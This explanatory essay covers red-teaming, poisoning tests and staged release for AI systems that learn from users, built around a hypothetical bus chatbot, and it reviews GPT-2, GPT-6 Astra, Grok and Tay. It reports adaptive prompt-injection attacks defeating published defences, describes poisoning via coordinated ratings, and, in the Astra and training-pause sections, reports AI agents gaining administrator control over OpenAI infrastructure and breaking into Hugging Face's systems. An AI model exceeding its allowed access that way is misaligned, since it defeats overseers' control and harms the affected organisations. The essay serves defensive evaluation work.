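By 2026, automated attackers had begun to outperform human red-teamers, at least for prompt injection. OpenAI's attacker found more working attacks than people had on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that human red-teaming may be close to its limit, especially on Google's Gemini models. Their stronger automated attacker could reliably trick models that had looked robust in public tests.

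Both sides in these comparisons have a fixed goal. A program can search for better ways to make an agent delete a file, but somebody first has to identify that as a harm. The bus company therefore needs people to find new kinds of abuse, and can use programs to look for more examples of each kind.

### Attack, update, then ask as a stranger

Most red-team exercises end with the system's reply to the attacker, but with a learning system the damage may appear only after an update, in another user's conversation. The University of Calgary's simulations of agents with memory showed a similar delay.

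The team therefore attacks a private copy of the chatbot and lets the update loop run with all its filters and limits switched on. It then questions the copy from accounts that have had no contact with the attackers. Some of these accounts should be new, and others should have the ordinary notes of a regular passenger.

As in the test of the cap on a single account, the team asks the same questions of a control copy that learns only from the honest input. The team needs this control because ordinary learning changes answers too, so comparing the attacked copy with the starting version would not isolate the effect of the attack. If the number 9 really moved to a new stop that week, both the attacked copy and the control could learn this, and the team would not mistake the change for an effect of the attack.

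Suppose five testers share 20 accounts for two weeks, and each account sends ten dishonest ratings about the number 9 every day. That makes 200 a day, as many as the pranksters sent, alongside the usual 40 honest ones. The testers also type false claims, and they can see each morning's results and change tactics.

| Day | What happens after the morning measurement | What that morning's measurement shows |
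|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attack begins | Whether the two copies start out alike |
| 2–7 | The attack continues, and both copies learn every night | Whether the attack affects strangers |
| 8–10 | The attack has stopped, but both copies keep learning | Whether the effect fades, stays or grows |
| 11 | Staff try to remove any damage | The effect of all the hostile input |
| 12–14 | Both copies keep learning | Whether the false claim comes back |

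Each morning, the team asks each copy 1,000 questions about the number 9 and counts the false answers. But with 14 measurements, chance alone may produce an alarming one. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is

$$1-0.95^{14} \approx 51\%.$$

To keep the overall chance at no more than 5%, the team can allow each morning only $0.05/14$, or about 0.36%. Let $p_1$ be the share of false answers from the attacked copy, $p_0$ the share from the control copy and $n$ the number of questions. The team treats the attack as successful if

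$$p_1-p_0 > 2.69\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

If the control copy gives 5 false answers and the attacked copy gives 20, the difference of 1.5 percentage points exceeds the threshold of about 1.3, so the attack has worked. If the attacked copy gave 17, the difference would be 1.2 points, just under the threshold for that result. A constant 2-point increase would trigger the alarm on about 84% of mornings, and a constant 1-point increase on about a third of them.

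The team should write down the stopping rule before the test begins. Once a result crosses the threshold, the team has found a failure, so it stops attacking and moves on to the quiet days and the repair. It also stops immediately if any hostile input leaks into the live service, but it does not stop early just because the first few mornings look clean.

A safeguard may only delay the damage. If the company quarantines new data for three days, what testers type on day 7 enters training on the night of day 10. A test that ended on the morning of day 8 would miss the effects of the last three of the seven days of attack.

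The threshold accounts for random variation in the answers but not in training. A second control copy would help, because if the two controls differ from each other as much as the attacked copy differs from them, the attack may have done nothing. The honest input is a recording, so the simulated passengers can't react to what the chatbot tells them. In real life, some commuters would repeat the false claim, which could make the damage worse than in the test.

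The company should also check that its attackers are skilled enough for the test. It can have them try the same attack on a copy with the filters and caps switched off. If they can't change that copy's answers either, a clean result on the protected copy is little evidence that the protections work.

Nobody seems to have published a red-team exercise that covers a deployed product's whole update loop, though companies may have run some privately. *ReSI* (2026) comes closest in one respect. It attacks a model, uses the successful attacks to choose new safety training, and then attacks the updated model. But the developer makes those updates to improve safety, so the method does not show what a model learns from hostile users. Feng and colleagues compared learning and frozen versions of a model in the laboratory, and Hillel and colleagues trained models on hostile ratings, but neither team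 tested a company's whole update loop.

### No agreed standard

Feffer and colleagues object that "red-teaming" can mean almost anything. Some of the six exercises they reviewed had a single round, while others used early results to choose later targets. Some tested for specific dangers, such as risks to national security, and others for anything "harmful". Specific examples of the failures found are public for only half of the exercises. None led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

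Their review of 104 research papers also found no agreement on what the term means. They conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater". All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so they don't dismiss the practice. They provide a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version the team will test, how much time it has, what would count as success and who must fix the problems it finds.

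Practitioners have reasons for not fully specifying how red-teaming is done. Ahmad and colleagues give testers broad instructions when OpenAI wants to discover new risks and precise ones when it wants to test a known risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unsettled how far red-teaming should be standardised. They offer their ontology as a step towards standardisation, but warn that such frameworks are often too restrictive and encourage other teams to use only the parts that suit them.

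This is a good defence of open-ended searches that find something. But if testers with no fixed target find nothing, nobody can say what they have ruled out. A company that wants to publish a clean result should therefore answer Feffer and colleagues' questions in advance, even if it also runs an open-ended search.

### The people and systems around the model

Red-teaming began in military planning, where one group's job was to challenge another's assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced it to attacking finished models. They propose applying it at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

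At inception, the bus company would ask whether the chatbot needs to learn from passengers at all. During maintenance, the team would check whether staff notice slow changes in the chatbot's answers or ignore alarms because most are false. At retirement, the team would ask what happens to the old conversations, since a successor trained on them could learn from an old prank recorded in them.

They also recommend three things that testing a model before launch does little of: monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour, sharing reports of flaws between companies, and exchanging findings between the people who study the model and those who study how the organisation uses it.

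Microsoft's work addresses part of the criticism. The flaw in the video application was outside the model, and its red team has worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how chatbots should respond to people in distress. But that team mainly tests existing products, and by then it may be too late to ask whether a feature should exist. Majumdar and colleagues propose a broader method but don't test whether it finds more problems. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, and that some lessons from ordinary computer security may not apply to AI.

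### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. Nasr and colleagues generated candidate attacks, scored them, and kept and revised the most promising, repeating the process many times. They tested 12 published defences this way. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

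Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks got past one defence, a model trained on known attacks, but the adaptive search got past it 96% of the time. Of four filters designed to detect attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user might not see. Their figures therefore describe determined and well-equipped attackers.

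The same red team can get different results by changing its method. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a tournament in which a red team attacked AI systems for programmers. In one round, only 22% of its attacks succeeded against a defender that had looked strong. After the team redesigned its method, over 90% succeeded in the next round, though the defender may also have changed between rounds.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the problem. *PISmith* (2026) tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that none could both resist adaptive attacks and stay useful for ordinary work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that did not fail used ordinary code to check each reply before the user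 saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

The bus company could use similar code to check every departure time its chatbot gives against the timetable. This works best when the developer can state exactly what a reply must not contain. It would not catch a chatbot that had learned to be rude or to favour one taxi firm.

OpenAI has responded by making adaptive attacks part of training, and has trained each of its main models since GPT-5.2 against successive automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues call the latest, GPT-5.6, the company's most robust model so far against prompt injection, but add that "robustness remains far from solved". At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of attack and repair can make a system cost more to break than an attacker would gain, even if it never becomes unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues similarly accept that filters can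 stop unsophisticated attackers.

The argument about effort works well for the bored individual with one free evening, but less well for the taxi firm, which may profit from a successful attack for months. It also fails once someone posts a working method online, because the next attacker needs almost no effort to use it.

Researchers have done much less of this work on defences against poisoning. Ju and colleagues tested their troll filters on trolls whose behaviour was fixed in advance. A troll who could see which ratings the filter rejected might do much better, so the testers should be able to change tactics during the two-week test.

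### What the bus company could claim

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can only try hard to break it and fail. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how hard they tried. Fifteen thousand failed attacks from a program that has learned nothing may be weaker evidence than a week of failed attacks by five people who have broken similar systems before. The rule of three also doesn't apply when people are searching for a weakness.

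Suppose the bus company's test raises no alarm. On the morning of day 11, when all the hostile input has been through training, the control copy gives 5 false answers in 1,000 and the attacked copy gives 7. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and a one-sided 95% margin adds about 0.6. The company could then write:

"Five testers who knew how our filters worked tried for seven days, using 20 accounts, to make the chatbot give false answers about the number 9. In the copy we tested, they raised the rate of such answers by no more than about 0.8 percentage points."

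This statement does not cover 500 accounts, a six-month campaign, a different bus or an attack through passengers' stored notes. It also describes only one training run, so the company should repeat the test before relying on such a small figure.

The live chatbot, meanwhile, has learned from two more weeks of public input. The test result is still a reasonable guide if the company has kept the same filters, caps and training method, because the test covered the whole learning loop as well as one set of parameters. The result is a much weaker guide if the company changes any of these or adds a new way for text to reach the system. The company would then need a new round of red-teaming, not just a rerun of the old attacks.

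## How should release be staged and watched?

A developer should open a learning system to more people only as fast as the developer gets better at noticing and reversing harm. The bus company's red-team test covered 20 accounts for a week, and some abuse will appear only when strangers use the chatbot. In a staged release, the company opens the system to larger and larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), developers should use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms, and substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

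### How large should each stage be?

The company can work out a safe size from its earlier formula for the number of people misled, $N = r\,(t_d+t_r)$, in which $t_d$ and $t_r$ are the hours staff take to detect an error and restore a good version. If only a share $s$ of the $r$ passengers who ask each hour get the new version, the company can keep the total within $N$ as long as

$$s \le \frac{N}{r\,(t_d+t_r)}.$$

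If passengers ask 60 questions an hour, staff take ten hours to notice a problem and restore the old version, and no more than 30 passengers may be misled, the new version can go to 5% of passengers. Cutting the ten hours to two would raise that to 25%. Before releasing it to everyone, staff would have to cut the time to half an hour, which probably means having a program check the answers against the timetable.

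Complaints reveal errors slowly when few passengers have the new version. If one misled passenger in 20 complains, the first complaint comes after 20 wrong answers on average. It would take 20 minutes to arrive if everyone had the new version, but nearly seven hours if 5% did.

| Stage | Who uses the new version | What it learns from | Example conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 employees for two weeks | Staff input | 3,000 test answers match the timetable, and staff can restore an earlier version |
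| Invited testers | 300 passengers for a month, some of them paid to attack it | Testers' input, after a three-day hold | The two-week attack raises no alarm, and no known fault affects other people |
| Small public share | 5% of visitors for a month, then 25% | Nothing at first, then public input mixed with older data | In drills, staff remove a planted claim within two hours before the rise to 25%, and within half an hour before full release |
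| Everyone | All visitors | Public input, with caps and holds | Automatic checks keep working; if they fail, the company goes back a stage |

The company should write down these conditions before each stage begins, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to relax them. Popularity with early users should not be enough to pass a stage, since the withdrawn GPT-4o update had pleased the small group who tried it first.

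The third stage starts with learning switched off because ratings from a small share of the public are easier to poison than ratings from a large one. The number 9 bus normally gets 40 honest ratings a day. If only 5% of passengers had access, it would get about two, and a single prankster who sent five would supply 71% of the bus's ratings. The company can open the service to the public and keep the logs without letting the model learn from them yet.

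### What small stages miss

A coordinated campaign will probably not show up in a small stage. If the company assigns 5% of visitors at random, two or three of the 50 pranksters will get the new version on average, which is too few to do what the whole group could. They may not even try, because there is little fun in a prank that hardly anyone sees. A one-month stage will also end before a taxi firm with a six-month plan has carried it out.

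Small release stages also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, a month without a failure among 5% of visitors is compatible with up to 60 failures in the next month if the system is then released to all visitors, even if nobody is searching for weaknesses.

Letting the developer choose which testers to invite is a problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access instead, which could bring in a wider range of uses. Auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

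### GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the decision, explains that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February and one with 355 million in May. A version with 774 million followed, then the full version with 1.5 billion, nine months after the first. Among its reasons for releasing the two largest versions, OpenAI cited "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and what it had learned from outside partners.

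OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, making a more powerful version public each time. Anyone could download each version and run it privately, so OpenAI could neither recall it nor see most of what people did with it. It found little misuse, but that is weaker evidence that little occurred than it would be for a service OpenAI could monitor. Staging also depends on keeping later versions private until their planned release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the model's parameters leaked 12 days later.

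When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited advanced cyber work to approved testers. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The company delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards. On 3 September it began opening Astra's other functions to selected businesses, with developers and paying users to follow within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the approved testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

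OpenAI said it would widen this access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but it gave no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met this condition. Choosing people who defend networks as testers is a sensible way to limit harm, but they are better placed to show whether the safeguards obstruct legitimate work than to show what criminals will try.

Everyone else gets a version that is trained to refuse. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the previous model. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also runs classifiers, applies stricter limits to high-risk accounts and has a team that responds to new findings around the clock. It warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate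 work. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes users' frustration with the staggered release and an apology from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The staff stage also needed monitoring. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that during internal testing, an experimental version gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately.

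On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate model for security research, and invited organisations to apply for access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI therefore still requires approval to use its strongest cyber functions.

### Grok's image editing

xAI's release of image editing in Grok shows what can happen without such limits. At the end of 2025, people on X began using the new feature to undress women and children in photographs, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. They replied to a photo with a short request, and Grok posted the altered picture in public.

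Users misused a working function of Grok, which edited photographs as they asked. Nobody had to poison the model by changing what it had learned, so removing hostile input from its training data would not have helped.

The number of images Grok made rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

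The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over eleven days. Its count also included men, children and people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could make that total about a fifth too high or too low. The group did not establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so three million is not a count of non-consensual images.

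xAI could have foreseen this. People had made such pictures with other tools for years, and one website for them had hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos in 2023. Yet X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never assessed Grok, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

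A small public release would very likely have revealed the problem. Even if only 1% of the early images had been sexualised, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Outsiders documented the problem within days of the surge beginning. On 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. A small release might still have understated the eventual scale because, as The Guardian reported, users taught one another what to type.

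X restricted the feature in steps:

- On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's account on X to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism noted that people who paid could still undress strangers.
- By 15 January it had said that nobody could use that account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own app and website still allowed sexual images.
- In February, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*.

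X limited who could use Grok's image editing before it limited what the editing could do. X would have protected people sooner if it had switched off editing everywhere for photographs of people, then restored it after tests. The images were also slow to come down, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

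Regulators acted quickly at first but had not reached final decisions by early December 2026. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened a case on 12 January. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It has not announced a provisional finding, but it could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the law does not cover that.

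The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first such lawsuits by US states against SpaceX, now the parent company of xAI and X. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### What to watch in a learning system

Monitoring for misuse means looking at what the system produces. If the system learns from its users, staff also need to monitor what goes into it, because they may be able to stop a poisoning attempt before the next training run. Three signs are worth checking every day.

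Sudden agreement among new accounts is suspicious when established users disagree with them. Suppose passengers normally give the number 9 timetable a thumbs-down 20% of the time. If 12 accounts opened this week rate it independently at that rate, the chance of 11 or more thumbs-down is

$$12 \times 0.2^{11} \times 0.8 + 0.2^{12} \approx 0.0000002,$$

or about one in five million. The ratings are therefore almost certainly not ordinary ones, but that doesn't make them dishonest. If established passengers have also started to object, the timetable may be wrong.

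Drift is a gradual change in the answers to a fixed set of questions. The company should compare each version with the launch version as well as with yesterday's. Suppose the rate of wrong answers starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a night. With 1,000 questions, random variation between two nights can easily reach one percentage point, so no single night looks unusual. After 30 nights the rate is 8%, and a comparison with the launch version clearly shows the change.

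Bursts of near-identical input can reveal people copying from shared instructions. A program can measure how similar two messages are by counting the three-word sequences they have in common. "The number 9 no longer runs" and "the number 9 bus no longer runs" share two of their seven different sequences, or 29%, which is high for messages from strangers. The method can miss reworded copies, since "they've scrapped the 9" shares no sequences with either message. Passengers stuck at the same stop may also type much the same thing, so a burst is a reason to hold the data for inspection, not to delete it.

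### When something goes wrong

Suppose staff discover one morning that the chatbot is telling passengers the number 9 has been cancelled. They should first stop the learning by cancelling that night's training job and setting aside the data queued for it. Passengers won't notice this step, and staff can easily reverse it if the alarm is false, so they can take it on suspicion alone.

Next they restrict the output. For example, they can replace every answer about the number 9 with the official timetable while the chatbot keeps answering other questions.

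Staff then restore a clean version. If the company has kept 30 nightly versions, they can find the first bad one in at most five tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeating. This method is reliable only if the error persisted once it appeared. The last version that answers correctly may still have learned from hostile input, so it is safer to restore a version saved before the first suspicious message in the logs.

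After that, staff remove the tainted data, including the pranksters' messages and ratings, messages from sincere passengers who repeated the claim, and any notes or reward model derived from them. They can then retrain, ask the number 9 questions again, and restart the learning if the answers are right.

Finally, the company gives users a full account of when the false answers began and ended and what it has done about them. It should send a short warning earlier, as soon as staff restrict the output, because somebody may be walking home from a stop where the bus is about to arrive.

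Stopping the service and stopping the learning are separate actions. If the company takes the chatbot offline but leaves the nightly training job running, the next version will still learn from the poisoned logs, and if it stops only the job, today's version will keep misleading people. Suspending Tay ended its posts but would not by itself have removed anything it had learned. An assistant with stored memory needs separate controls for saving notes and for using them, because a planted note keeps affecting its answers after it stops saving new ones.

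OpenAI paused certain training runs in the summer of 2026 because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause lasted two weeks while OpenAI improved isolation and monitoring, and it held back some larger runs for longer. The pause did not apply to models already in public use.

### Bug bounties and incident databases

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and it can run for as long as a system is in use. The best evidence for paying by results comes from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, where prizes averaged less than $5 per successful attack, before the cost of judging. But the contest was short and the models didn't change during it, so it can't show how well a permanent bounty would find poisoning.

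An ordinary bounty is also a poor fit for a learning system, because proving that the chatbot can be poisoned may mislead real passengers. The company should give bounty hunters a private copy with its own update loop. It also needs a way to compare how serious their reports are. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

Incident databases help developers learn from other companies' failures. A team planning an image editor could read about Grok and write the abuse case in a few minutes. The databases are less useful for counting how often failures happen. The OECD's monitor, for example, lists the Grok affair at least twice, as *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). An AI system wrote both summaries, and one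 describes all of the roughly three million images as non-consensual, which the original research had not established.

### Who bears the cost of learning from release?

Peter Lee defended Tay by arguing that a company has to learn about misuse partly from its mistakes, which leaves open who should bear the harm from them. Critics object that it falls on the public, who did not agree to join the experiment. Miller and colleagues proposed using volunteers, who would have agreed to take part.

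The critics have much the stronger case on Grok. The women in the photographs had not agreed to test anything, and Grok could harm them even if they never used it. "I didn't give you my permission," one of them wrote under a picture of herself. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reports that X answered the states' lawsuits by saying that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms, and that it would "keep testing and adjusting those protections as these abusers change tactics". The US Justice Department had argued in August that only the users were to blame, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. Users are to blame for the pictures they request, but a company can still be at fault for releasing a tool it could have expected them to abuse. xAI also didn't need millions of images to learn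 that people would use a photo editor this way.

Lee's argument is stronger when the abuse really is new and the harm is small and easy to reverse. The bus company could reasonably try its chatbot on 5% of visitors if it tells them it is a trial, shows the official timetable beside every answer, and pays for a taxi when a wrong answer makes someone miss the last bus. But a driver whom a harasser wants to accuse of theft can't opt out of that trial, so the company should test for false accusations with invented people before the public can use the chatbot.
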